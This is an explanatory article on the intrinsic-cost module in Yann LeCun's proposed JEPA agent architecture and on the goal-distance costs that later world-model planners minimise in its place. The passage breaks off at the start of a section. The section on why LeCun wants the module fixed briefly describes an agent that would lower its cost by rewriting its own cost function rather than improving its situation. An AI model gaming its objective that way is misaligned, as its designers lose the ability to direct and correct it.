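# Why no intrinsic-cost module has been built for objective-driven JEPA agents

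## What is the intrinsic cost meant to do in LeCun's proposed agent?

The intrinsic cost is part of a design for autonomous AI agents that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published in June 2022. It is a function that takes in a description of the agent's situation and outputs a single number, which is high when the situation is bad for the agent and low when it is good. Human designers write the function in advance, and training does not change it. The agent chooses its actions to keep the number low over the long run, so the function plays roughly the role that pain and hunger play in an animal.

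In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun presents the design as a vision and says the paper is not a technical one in the usual sense. He notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems trained on enormous amounts of expert data and millions of simulated trials were still less reliable than people. He attributes the difference to internal models of how the world works, which let people imagine an action before trying it. His agent is an attempt to build the same ability from six modules. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview from his employer, Meta AI, briefly describes them: perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor that proposes actions, a short-term memory, and a "configurator" that sets up the other modules for the task at hand. The intrinsic cost is one half of the cost module,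 and understanding what it does requires first understanding the prediction and planning around it.

### Embeddings and the world model

A camera delivers an image as a large grid of pixel values, most of which have no bearing on what the agent should do next. The perception module therefore passes each observation x through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into an embedding, s = Enc(x). The embedding is a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and it stands for the state of the world inside the agent. The other modules work from it. The world model takes the current embedding and a candidate action and predicts the next embedding:

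s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

Here t is the time step and a[t] is the action at step t. The world model can take its own prediction and a further action as input to predict the step after that. It can repeat this for as many steps as its predictions stay accurate.

To train such a model, LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It takes two related inputs, such as a stretch of video and the stretch that follows. Two encoders turn these inputs into embeddings, and a predictor tries to predict the second embedding from the first. The training error is the distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. The appeal is that the system never has to generate the future frame, which is full of details no model could predict, such as leaves in the wind, ripples on a pond, or the texture of a carpet. If a car is approaching a fork in the road, the embedding can keep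 the car's position and speed and leave out the trees. Whether the car will go left or right can't be predicted from the past either, but it matters, so the predictor gets an extra input, a "latent variable", whose values represent the different possible outcomes.

The encoders could reduce the prediction error to zero by producing the same vector for every input, a failure known as collapse. To guard against this, LeCun's training criteria also reward embeddings that carry as much information as possible about their inputs, and they limit how much information the latent variable can supply. The contents of an embedding therefore depend on a trade-off between being informative and being predictable. Nobody decides that the fortieth number will represent "distance to the stove", which makes it harder to design a fixed function that takes the vector as input.

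### Planning as a search for low cost

A world model forecasts a robot's fall down the stairs as readily as its arrival at the door. Something else has to make one outcome better than the other, and that is the cost, written C(s): a number for each embedding, with lower numbers better. Planning is then a search for the sequence of actions whose predicted consequences have the lowest total cost. LeCun calls this "Mode-2", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2" for slow, deliberate thought, and lays it out as a cycle:

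1. The encoder turns the current observation into an embedding, s[0], and the cost module scores it.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the embeddings that would follow, s[1] to s[T].
4. The cost module scores each predicted embedding, and the planner adds up the scores: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. The actor alters the sequence so as to lower F. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until it settles on a cheap sequence.
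6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again from a fresh observation.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs for later training.

Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control. Step 5 is fastest if every module is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how much a small change in its input would change its output. The actor can then work backwards through the predictions to calculate how to change each action to reduce the total cost. If the cost changes too abruptly for this method, or the actions are discrete choices, LeCun proposes tree search and similar methods instead. When the future is uncertain, the planner can run the world model with several values of the latent variable and look for the action sequence with the lowest average cost, or one whose cost is both low on average and varies little.

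The design also has a faster mode, "Mode-1", which is closer to habit. A separate network, the policy, goes straight from embedding to action, and LeCun would train it to copy what Mode-2 planning had produced earlier. In Mode-1 the agent acts without making a forecast or consulting a cost, so the cost module influences a habit only through the earlier plans from which the habit was copied.

### The cost module

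LeCun splits the cost into a part that never changes and a part that learns, and defines each as a weighted sum:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s), or Σ uᵢICᵢ(s) for short

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s), or Σ vⱼTCⱼ(s)

The argument s is an embedding of either the present situation or one that the world model has predicted. C(s) is its total cost, which LeCun calls "energy" and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. IC(s) is the intrinsic cost, with k terms ICᵢ that each represent one drive, such as low battery. TC(s) is the trainable critic, with l terms of its own. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ, which determine how much each term counts in the sum. A term can be negative, which is how LeCun accounts for pleasure.

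The intrinsic cost scores only the current state. When a robot walks away from its charger with a full battery, the low-battery term is small, and a planner that looks ten steps ahead may miss that the battery will run low at step five hundred. The critic is meant to estimate such later costs without simulating every step in between. To train it, the agent takes a past state from memory and the intrinsic cost it recorded some time afterwards, and adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the state. The configurator can also use the critic to set subgoals, by switching on a learned term that is low when the subgoal is met.

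An example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect the agent's choice. Suppose a delivery robot has two drives, one against heavy contact forces and one against a low battery, and a single critic term for its remaining distance to the destination. The direct route leads through clutter and scores 4 for force, 1 for battery and 0 for distance. A detour scores 0, 3 and 1. With every weight at one, the robot takes the detour because its total is lower, 4 against 5. If the weight on force is halved, the direct route's total drops to 3 and the robot takes that instead, although the force term itself hasn't changed.

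LeCun allows the configurator to adjust the weights of the intrinsic cost's terms but advises against anything more elaborate, since complex modulation could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He reserves more flexible adjustment for the critic. The list of intrinsic terms and the way each is computed therefore stay fixed, but because the weights can change, a term could in principle be turned down to almost nothing.

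### The drives

LeCun gives a mixed list of examples across two passages, one in the overview of the architecture and one in the section on the cost module.

| What the term responds to | Effect on the cost | Purpose or animal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Overload from external forces | Raises it | Pain |
| Dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity; a fire close by | Raises it | Instinctive fear |
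| Low energy reserves, excessive power consumption | Raises it | Hunger |
| Wielding a dangerous tool | Raises it | None given |
| Standing up and walking, for a legged robot | Lowers it | Learning a basic skill |
| A new situation | Lowers it | Curiosity and exploration |
| An action with an observable effect | Lowers it | A sense of agency, and more varied training data |
| Company of humans, interaction with them, praise from them | Lowers it | Social behaviour |
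| Joy in nearby humans | Lowers it | Empathy |
| Pain in humans | Raises it | Something like empathy |
| Fulfilling "a particular program" | Lowers it | None given |

The costs in the first few rows are meant to protect the machine. LeCun calls them obvious, and he has some reason to think the agent could at least predict them well. Elsewhere in the paper, he suggests giving the agent a separate model of its own body, arguing that a motor command's effect on the agent is easier to predict than its effect on the rest of the world.

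Curiosity has a different function, which is to send the agent to places where the world model's predictions are still inexact or uncertain. A world model is limited by the variety of situations in its training, and an agent that stayed in one corner of a room would learn only about that corner. This is about as close as LeCun comes to explaining how any drive would work. The social drives differ again because they track somebody else's state. Drives can also conflict with the task. A kitchen robot has to pick up a knife, and it will do so only if the task counts for more than the drive to avoid dangerous tools.

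All these drives steer behaviour indirectly, which LeCun prefers. He distinguishes four ways to specify what an agent does. A programmer can write rules for its behaviour, or a designer can write an objective and let the agent find the actions. The agent can also copy an expert's actions, or watch the expert and infer the objective behind them. LeCun considers objectives simpler to engineer than rules and more robust, because a prescribed behaviour fails when conditions change, whereas a planner with an objective can look for another way to meet it. Inferring an objective from an expert, known as inverse reinforcement learning, also yields a cost function, but in his scheme that function goes into the critic, while the intrinsic cost has to come from people.

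### Why LeCun wants the module fixed

LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed both to learning and to outside modification, to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He does not explain how the collapse would happen, but the mechanism is not hard to infer. An agent that could train its own intrinsic cost could lower it either by improving its situation or by changing the function so that the existing situation scores well, and the second is nearly always easier. A robot that had retrained its hunger term could have a low cost even with a flat battery, so it would not recharge and would soon stop working. An encoder can collapse in a similar way during training, by producing a constant output that makes the prediction error vanish. Changes to the intrinsic cost would also make the critic drift, because the intrinsic cost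 is its training target.

The agent's likes and dislikes can change even though the intrinsic cost is fixed. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), lecture notes from a summer school where LeCun taught, the intrinsic cost models basic needs such as pain, pleasure and hunger, while changes in the critic model what culture, norms and other people add. LeCun makes a similar distinction between emotions in the 2022 paper, where pain is an output of something like the intrinsic cost and fear is the anticipation of such an output by something like the critic. He likens the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a structure deep in the mammalian brain. On this account, an agent could acquire many new aversions, but all of them would be predictions about the same fixed set of discomforts.

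### How it differs from a reward

LeCun accepts that a cost is a negative reward, but he insists that the intrinsic cost differs from the reward in most reinforcement learning in where the function sits. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and adjusts itself to receive more. The environment usually supplies the reward, and the agent doesn't know the function that produces it. The agent can find out an action's reward only by taking the action. It also can't calculate which small change in its behaviour would increase the reward, so it has to estimate this from many trials. In LeCun's design, the function is inside the agent, in a form that the planner can evaluate on any state, including predicted states.

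An agent that learns from rewards alone has to touch a hot stove, or come close to it, before the reward provides any information about the danger. An agent whose intrinsic cost includes a heat term can predict the state in which its gripper rests on the stove, compute a high cost for that state, and drop the plan. Dawid and LeCun explain that the agent can predict an action's cost without taking any real action because the cost function is known and every module is differentiable. LeCun expects this to save a great deal of trial and error, and expects most of the learning to take place in the world model, with rewards in a minor role.

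LeCun's agent differs sharply from the plainest kind of reinforcement learning, but less from other kinds. Some methods already train a critic to approximate future reward, and LeCun compares his own critic to theirs. Programmers also often write the reward for simulated environments, so both approaches may depend on a person who can put the aim into code. LeCun's agent gains access to the cost function, but somebody still has to write it. For the stove example to work, the function must include a term that detects dangerous heat in a predicted embedding.

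### From drives to guardrails

The 2022 descriptions of the intrinsic cost said little about safety. Meta AI's February preview gave two examples of what it would register: damage to the agent and "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints". In April, LeCun's slides for a physics colloquium, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022), described the module as "hard-wired drives and behaviors". The June version dropped the behavioural constraints and gave a long list of rather animal-like drives. It mentioned "guardrails" in the passage on the configurator's weights, but gave no example.

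A year later, safety had become central. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, LeCun (2023) proposed "steerable and safe" systems as the alternative to large language models, which he held could not be made factual, non-toxic or controllable. The planner minimises two kinds of objective. A task objective measures how far the predicted state is from the goal, and a guardrail objective is an immutable term that ensures safety. In the diagrams, the task cost applies to the final predicted state, whereas the guardrail costs apply along the whole predicted trajectory, so a plan that reaches the goal by passing through something dangerous would still score badly.

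LeCun extends the scheme to planning at several levels of detail. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris and sets the subgoal of getting to the airport. The level below turns that into going down to the street and taking a taxi. Every level has guardrails, but the slide labels them only "Guardrail1" and "Guardrail2", with no description of what either would forbid.

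LeCun is more specific about conversation, where the agent would plan an embedding of its whole answer and a language model would then turn that embedding into words. The plan would minimise a task cost and several guardrail costs, covering factuality, toxicity and style. He claims that such a system would not need the usual fine-tuning on human ratings of its answers, and that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". Those guarantees depend on how well the cost functions measure what they are meant to measure. A factuality guardrail, for example, would have to take a planned answer and return a measure of how false it is, and LeCun does not say in the slides how to get such a function.

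In March 2024, LeCun gave a lecture to Harvard's mathematics department, again titled *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun 2024), with much the same diagrams but a stronger claim. In the 2023 slides he had concluded that guardrail objectives can make such systems safe, and in 2024 he changed this to "safe by construction". He also gave guardrail objectives a political role, with open-source AI platforms sharing them. In both talks, his answer to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want, is trial and error in sandboxed systems. He compares designing objectives to making laws, which societies have long experience of doing. Trial and error is compatible with an immutable module if the trials happen between versions of the agent, so that its makers could revise the cost function but the agent could not.

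Like the intrinsic cost, the guardrails are fixed, but their purpose is narrower. Hunger, curiosity and a liking for company have no obvious place in a scheme of one task plus some safety terms. The 2023 slides still include the older picture of the cost module with its "hard-wired drives", and the 2024 slides still have a box for the intrinsic cost in the diagram of the whole agent, but LeCun does not explain in either set how the two schemes fit together. Most likely, the guardrails are some of the ICᵢ, and the task objective belongs with the critic, which was already meant to represent subgoals.

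LeCun is also inconsistent about what a guardrail is. He mostly treats it as a cost in the sum that the planner minimises, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. But on the dialogue slide the guardrail modules "implement constraints", and a strict constraint rules out a plan however large the gain. The 2022 equations include only the sum of costs.

### What the paper leaves blank

LeCun does not give a formula for any of the drives on his list, a sensor that it would read, or a test of whether the finished term works. Even for force overload, about the simplest of them, a designer would have to decide which joints to measure, where to set the threshold and how steeply the cost rises beyond it. For joy in nearby humans, the designer would first have to define what counts as joy.

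The equations add the terms together, so the terms need a common scale. The weights would have to determine, for example, how much battery charge is equivalent to a bystander's pain. LeCun gives no values or limits for them, and no way of choosing them beyond leaving the job to the configurator, which he calls the most mysterious part of the proposal. Each ICᵢ is also a function of a single state, which works for a low battery but less well for curiosity, because whether a situation is new depends on what the agent has met before, and whether an action had an effect depends on comparing the states before and after it. The state s could include the necessary history, but LeCun does not discuss this for the drives. He also leaves unclear what the bodily terms take as input. He describes them as proprioceptive measurements, which suggests direct readings from sensors in the robot's body, but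 in the equations their input is a learned state supplied by perception or the world model.

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes copied out what he took to be every specific statement about the intrinsic cost in LeCun's paper. The passages fill a few paragraphs. Byrnes, who works full-time on what code should go into such a module, found some brief, vague ideas about what it might contain and nothing like pseudocode for building it. He missed a remark about safety guardrails in the configurator section, but that remark mentions guardrail terms without describing one, so it does not change his finding.

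LeCun's proposal is a vision paper in which every module is a sketch, so one can fairly say that the intrinsic cost should not be singled out. Byrnes anticipates this reply and rejects it on the ground that what a powerful machine is motivated to do is not one engineering detail among others. A narrower answer, which applies however powerful the machine becomes, is that LeCun mostly acknowledges where the other modules are sketchy. His section on what is missing from the proposal covers training the world model from video, handling latent variables, the actor's search procedure, the short-term memory and the configurator, but not the intrinsic cost. The February preview from Meta AI lists the critic, the configurator and the memory among the parts "still to be defined", and the intrinsic cost appears in that list only as a quantity for the memory to store. LeCun regarded the world model as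 the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades to come. He seems to have regarded the drives as the easy part, since he writes that specifying behaviour through an objective is simpler than programming it because it "merely requires to design an objective".

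## What do the planners built so far minimise instead?

LeCun and his colleagues gave the planners they built an objective much simpler than his list of drives. A person supplies a picture of how the scene should look at the end of a task, and the planner searches for actions that minimise the distance between the embedding of the predicted outcome and the embedding of the picture. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes LeCun's cost module in its text, but in its example figure a robot arm's only cost is the distance from the last imagined state to the goal state.

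The encoder turns the goal image into an embedding, g = Enc(goal image), and the planner computes the distance between g and s[T], the embedding that the world model predicts for the end of the plan. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the prediction were (0.5, 0.9) and the goal (0.2, 0.5). The differences are 0.3 and 0.4. The L1 distance is their sum, 0.7. The L2 distance, or straight-line distance, is the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², which is 0.5. Some planners leave out the square root and use 0.25. Real embeddings contain tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The formula still works after someone retrains the encoder, because the same encoder processes the goal image and the current observation.

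### The plain goal distance

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built the simplest version, with LeCun as a co-author. They did not train an encoder. They took DINOv2, an existing image encoder, and froze it. It divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The team then trained a world model to predict these numbers from recent images and actions, using recorded movements with no rewards attached. The cost of a plan is

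C = ‖s[T] − g‖²

which is the squared L2 distance between the final predicted embedding and the goal. There is no other term, and the states along the way do not count.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method to search for a low-cost action sequence. It samples a batch of random action sequences, scores each one using the world model, keeps the few lowest-cost sequences, and samples the next batch near them. With 100 sequences per batch and ten rounds, planning took 53 seconds on one GPU. The robot then carries out the first few actions and replans.

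Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on six simulated tasks, with start and goal states drawn at random and each goal given to the planner as an image. Over 50 trials per task, the planner steered a ball through a maze to the goal in 98% of cases, crossed from one room to another through a door in 96%, moved a two-jointed arm into a given pose in 92%, and pushed a T-shaped block into position in 90%. In the other two tasks, a robot arm rearranged a rope or swept about a hundred loose particles into a square. Over ten trials of each, DINO-WM's final shapes were closer to the intended ones than those of the three other world models tested. It succeeded in 82% of trials with walls and doors in new places, but in only 34% with new block shapes.

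Zhou and colleagues' planner did much worse when it used a differentiable cost to calculate improvements to its actions than when it sampled actions at random. When it had to commit to a whole sequence without replanning, the calculated changes reached the goal in 22% of mazes, against 80% for sampling. On block pushing, the figures were 28% and 86%. This weakens half of LeCun's case for putting the cost inside the agent, which was that planners would gain from a differentiable cost. The other half still holds, since the planner could score states it had only imagined. But a planner that works by sampling doesn't need a smooth cost, so a drive for it could be as crude as an on/off switch.

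DINO-WM can also take in proprioceptive readings, which describe the position and movement of the robot's body. Zhou and colleagues attached them to the image embedding to improve the world model's predictions. LeCun's bodily drives could use these readings, but no term in DINO-WM's cost depends on whether the body is in good condition.

### Summing the distance, and reversing it

DINO-WM's cost does not distinguish between a plan that reaches the goal at once and waits there and a plan that wanders and arrives at the last step. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, another project with LeCun as a co-author, used a cost that does. Their system is called PLDM, for "planning with a latent dynamics model", and it learns its own encoder. It adds up the distance at every predicted step:

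C = ‖g − s[1]‖ + ‖g − s[2]‖ + … + ‖g − s[H]‖

H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. If one plan has distances from the goal of 3, 2 and 0 and another has 1, 1 and 0, they tie under DINO-WM's formula, but PLDM's formula gives totals of 5 and 2. PLDM's planner therefore favours early progress. It scores the states along the way only by their distance from the goal.

The tasks were again about reaching a place. In one, a dot had to travel from one room to another through a door and stop within 1.4 pixels of a randomly chosen target, in an image 64 pixels wide. PLDM did this in 79.6% of trials, but only 34.4% when the training data contained no movements through the door. HILP, a rival method, scored 100% in both cases. But after training on as few as five maze layouts, PLDM could find its way through new ones where the other methods failed. On a single familiar maze, nearly all the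 methods did well, and PLDM scored 99%. Planning took about 13 seconds per episode, compared with a tenth of a second for the fastest method without a world model.

Sobal and colleagues also tested avoidance by adding a second dot that chased the agent along the shortest path. At every step, they gave the planner the chaser's state in place of the goal and flipped the sign of the cost, so the planner maximised the distance instead of minimising it. The agent evaded the chaser more successfully than HILP did, and they didn't have to retrain the encoder or the world model.

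This is the closest any of these prototypes comes to instinctive fear, and it shows that a planner can minimise a new cost as soon as someone writes one. But the experimenters chose what the agent should avoid, supplied its state at each step, and switched the agent from approach to avoidance. The agent also had no other task, whereas a drive in LeCun's sense would have to work while the agent pursued one, and detect the threat without help.

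A different kind of extra term would penalise uncertainty. If several world models disagree about where a plan leads, the planner could add their disagreement to the cost and so avoid plans that look good only because the prediction is wrong. Sobal and colleagues mention an earlier method, MOPO, that used such disagreement to restrain what an agent learned from recorded data, but the cost in the February 2025 version of their paper has no uncertainty penalty. Such a penalty would at least depend on the agent's own condition instead of the task, but it would conflict with LeCun's curiosity drive, which favours uncertain places.

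### A robot arm and three pictures

Assran and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, moved from simulation to real robots. They first trained an encoder on a large collection of videos. They then froze it and trained a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm, where "AC" stands for "action-conditioned". The recordings included failures as well as successes, with no labels to tell them apart. The cost has the same form as in DINO-WM, with the L1 distance in place of the squared one:

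C = ‖s[T] − g‖₁

The encoder represents a single image with about 360,000 numbers, and the cost compares all of them with those of the goal image. The world model also receives the gripper's position and orientation and how far it is open, but the cost has no separate terms for these.

The team tested the system on two arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training recordings, with ten trials per task in each. It moved the gripper to a position shown in a picture in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved each object to a new position while holding it in 75%. It succeeded at pick-and-place, which means lifting an object and putting it down elsewhere, in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a robot policy trained by imitation, succeeded at pick-and-place in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. Each percentage comes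 from only 20 trials, so small differences mean little, which probably explains why picking up and placing the cup seems easier than just grasping it.

Pick-and-place did require intermediate images, so the experimenters gave the planner pictures of the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in its final place. The planner switched between them on a fixed schedule, working towards the first for four time steps, the second for ten and the third for four, and then stopped. In LeCun's design the configurator would divide a task into subgoals, but here the experimenters did it by choosing the images and step counts.

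A planner that looks only a short way ahead needs a cost that falls almost continuously. To put a cup on the far side of a table, the arm may first have to move away from its final position to fetch the cup, which can make the scene look less like the goal. In the one setting that Assran and colleagues describe in full, the planner looked one action ahead. They note that pick-and-place without intermediate images would require planning further ahead, which is hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

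The V-JEPA 2 paper also compares V-JEPA 2-AC with a planner that used Cosmos, a video-generation model, and minimised the same kind of goal distance in Cosmos's own embedding. The Cosmos planner reached the target position in 80% of trials but failed every pick-and-place trial. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. Because both planners minimised essentially the same goal distance, the difference in performance must come from the world model and the amount of search each planner could do.

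The system's one restriction that resembles a safety measure is a limit of about 13 centimetres on how far a single action could move the gripper. Assran and colleagues imposed it because larger movements were rare in the training data, so the world model would have predicted them badly. The limit may also have kept the arm from hitting things hard, but that was not its purpose, and the cost function has no term for contact force or for dropping the object.

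### Terms for invalid actions and unsafe states

One prototype does have something like guardrails in its formula. Bar, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Navigation World Models*, trained a model that predicts what a moving robot's camera will see next. LeCun is again a co-author, but the model is not a JEPA. It generates future images with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The planner compares the final generated image with a goal image. Its cost is

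C = −S(s[T], g) + Σ 1(a[t] is not a valid action) + Σ 1(s[t] is not a safe state)

S is a score for how similar the two images would look to a person, so the first term is low when the robot ends up where the picture was taken. Each sum runs over the steps of the plan, and 1(…) is a large penalty if the condition in the brackets is true and zero otherwise. Bar and colleagues give "never go left then right" as an example of a rule about actions, and "never explore the edge of the cliff" as one about states. As written, their second sum stops one step before the end, so a plan whose last step led to the cliff edge would not be penalised, but this is probably an indexing mistake.

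They tested only the rules about actions. Each of the three rules fixed the order in which the robot could make different movements. One allowed only forward motion for the first five steps, and another required the robot to move sideways before it went forward. The plans obeyed all three rules and mostly ended only slightly further from the target than unconstrained plans. However, the team enforced the rules by setting the forbidden movements to zero before the search began, so the planner could not propose a violation and no penalty had to outweigh an attractive goal. In LeCun's terms, this was a test of a hard constraint, and it gives little evidence about how a guardrail would work as one cost among several.

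Bar and colleagues report no experiment with the unsafe-state term and do not explain how to decide whether a state is safe. For the cliff example, someone would have to supply a function that detects a cliff edge in a predicted embedding. The notation 1(s[t] is not a safe state) is a placeholder for that function, much as LeCun's ICᵢ is a placeholder for a drive.

The search method would also have limited what the term could achieve. Except when testing the rules about actions, the team assumed that the robot would travel in a straight line, and the planner chose only where the line ended and which way the robot then faced. Such a planner could stop the robot short of a cliff but could not plan a route around it. Because the plans covered just two seconds, this simplification may not have worsened the test results much.

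Those tests compared planned paths with paths that robots had actually taken in recorded data, so the result is an average error instead of a success rate. On RECON, a set of outdoor recordings, the planner's error was 1.13, compared with 1.87 and 1.93 for two existing navigation policies. On HuRoN, which contains thousands of indoor encounters between a robot and people, its error was 4.12, worse than either policy and about the same as always driving straight ahead. Bar and colleagues also found that the model often struggled to predict how pedestrians would move, and a term for the safety of people nearby would have to rely on those predictions.

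They present the constraints as a convenience for the user, who can add a rule such as "no left turns" after training. This is hard to do with existing navigation policies. A rule that a user adds for one trip and removes for the next is closer to a task instruction than to LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost.

The table below sets out the four systems. "Final" means that the cost applies only to the last predicted state.

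| System | Main cost | Source of the goal | Extra terms | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues | Squared L2 distance, final | Image of a randomly drawn state | None | Maze 98%, door 96%, arm pose 92%, block pushing 90% |
| Navigation World Models, Bar and colleagues | Negative visual similarity, final | Image from recorded data | Invalid actions (tested as hard limits); unsafe states (no test reported) | Path error 1.13 on RECON and 4.12 on HuRoN |
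| PLDM, Sobal and colleagues | Distance summed over all steps | Image of a randomly drawn state | None; sign reversed for avoidance | Two rooms 79.6%, single maze 99% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues | L1 distance, final | Photograph; three for pick-and-place | None; limit on the size of each action | Reaching 100%, grasping 65% (cup) and 25% (box), pick-and-place 80% and 65% |

### What makes these planners succeed

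*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025), by Basile Terver and colleagues including LeCun, examines what makes these planners succeed. According to a survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the key was a world model that both takes the agent's actions as an input and predicts embeddings instead of pixels. These are properties of the world model, not of the cost the planner minimises.

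A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how easy the task was. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports a retest of DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC that included a robot that stood still. That robot scored 69 for full success, which is most of what the two planners scored without further training (75 and 80). A known solution scored 90. This objection is weaker for the original DINO-WM results, where one rival system scored zero on all four tasks with a success rate, so success on them was not automatic.

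In the retest, the researchers also tried several ways of searching for a plan. After they trained the world models further on the kind of data used in the test, DINO-WM scored between 82 and 86 with every search method, and V-JEPA 2-AC scored 83 or 84. If better search makes so little difference, the remaining errors probably come from the world model's predictions or from how the cost scores them.

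### Better-shaped distances

Several groups in 2026 focused on how plans are scored. JEPA training doesn't guarantee that a small distance between two embeddings means little work remains. Two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall may have almost identical embeddings even though the route between them is long. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the same point about handling objects, where the object's position and orientation relative to the goal matter but the planning cost may not reflect them. Their method, SCALE, reshapes the embedding space and led to more successful plans than *LeWorldModel* (2026), an earlier system that learns its encoder and world model together directly from images.

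Time is a natural measure of remaining work. HILP, which outperformed PLDM in the two-room task, learns embeddings whose distances are proportional to the number of steps between states. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) applies a similar idea to JEPA planners. On a block-pushing task and a cube task, its planner still minimises the L2 distance between embeddings, as LeWorldModel's does. Changing only the embeddings raised the success rate on the cube task by 14.2 percentage points.

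A planner could also replace the formula with a trained network D(s, g), which estimates how much work remains between a state s and a goal g. Such a cost may be far better than a plain distance, but it still needs a goal as input. A drive, IC(s), takes only the state, so it returns a number whether or not the agent has a task. In LeCun's scheme, D would belong with the trainable critic, so the improvements of 2026 are to the learned half of the cost module.

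*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) comes closest to being an exception. It describes a failure called "physical representation laziness", in which an encoder avoids collapse but still leaves out physical facts that the planner needs. The remedy is to train the encoder together with a readout, a small model that estimates physical quantities from the embedding. The planner can then use the readout to take explicit physical rules into account. The readout provides one part of a drive, a way to get from an embedding to a physical quantity, but a person still has to state the rules.

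### The hot plate

An example with invented numbers shows how a goal distance differs from a drive. A robot arm has to carry a cup across a table with a hot plate in the middle. Plan A goes over the hot plate and ends with a predicted embedding 0.10 from the goal. Plan B goes around it, which leaves slightly less time to position the cup, and ends 0.15 from the goal. A planner that minimises only distance picks plan A.

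Now add a heat term that is 1 if the arm passes over the hot plate at any point and 0 if it does not, and give it a weight u:

Cost of plan A = 0.10 + u × 1 = 0.10 + u

Cost of plan B = 0.15 + u × 0 = 0.15

Plan B has the lower cost only if the weight u is greater than 0.05. With a weight of 0.02, plan A has a cost of 0.12 and the arm still goes over the hot plate, but with a weight of 0.10 that cost rises to 0.20 and the arm goes round. The weight needed depends on how much farther from the goal plan B ends than plan A. If plan B ended 0.30 from the goal, the weight would have to exceed 0.20.

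None of the four prototypes had a cost term that would lead to this choice. The costs of DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC apply only to the final state, after the arm has passed the hot plate. PLDM's cost covers the intermediate states, but it measures only their distance from the goal, so it may well favour the direct route even more strongly. The unsafe-state term in *Navigation World Models* has the right form, and its large penalty would be equivalent to a large u, but it would first need a function that detects a hot plate.

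A better-shaped goal distance does not help either. A cost that measured the remaining work perfectly would make the planner favour plan A more strongly, because plan A does bring the cup closer to where it should go. The experimenters could instead make the arm go round the hot plate by supplying an intermediate picture that shows it to one side, as Assran and colleagues did for the stages of pick-and-place. But a person would then have to notice the danger and plan the detour, and do so again for the next table.

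### What a goal picture leaves out

A goal distance lasts for only one task. When the cup is in place, the cost is close to zero, and the planner has nothing to minimise until someone supplies another goal image. An intrinsic cost would keep changing. The battery would run down even while the robot stood idle, and eventually the robot would have a reason to move that no one had given it. This is a large part of what LeCun meant by autonomy, and a planner that needs someone to supply each goal image lacks it, however well it reaches those goals.

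DINO-WM, PLDM and V-JEPA 2-AC each minimise a single cost, so they have no terms to weigh against each other. Their results therefore provide no evidence about the part of LeCun's design in which the configurator balances the drives.

The goal picture is also an odd way to express what someone wants, because it specifies both too much and too little. In DINO-WM's block-pushing task, both the pusher and the block have to match the image, although a person who wanted the block moved would rarely care where the pusher ended up. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that goals in ordinary language might be more natural for robots outside the laboratory. A sentence would remove some of the unwanted detail, but it would still describe one task and would usually leave out the same things as the picture. A photograph of a cup on a table doesn't show how much charge the robot's battery has, or whether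 the arm passed over a hot plate to put the cup there.

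## Has anyone built an intrinsic cost, and why have research groups managed without one?

Searches of research papers up to December 2026 found no JEPA agent that plans with a fixed cost of its own, independent of any task. The searches covered hardwired intrinsic costs, immutable costs paired with a learned critic, homeostatic drives (which keep a quantity such as stored energy within bounds), curiosity, and safety terms in planning. They did not cover code releases or news reports, so they could have missed a module that someone released without a paper or that a company kept private.

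Under LeCun's definition, an intrinsic cost must stay fixed during training, apply even when the agent has no task, and be weighed against the task cost in the sum that the planner minimises. Several systems from 2026 meet some of these conditions.

### The closest candidates

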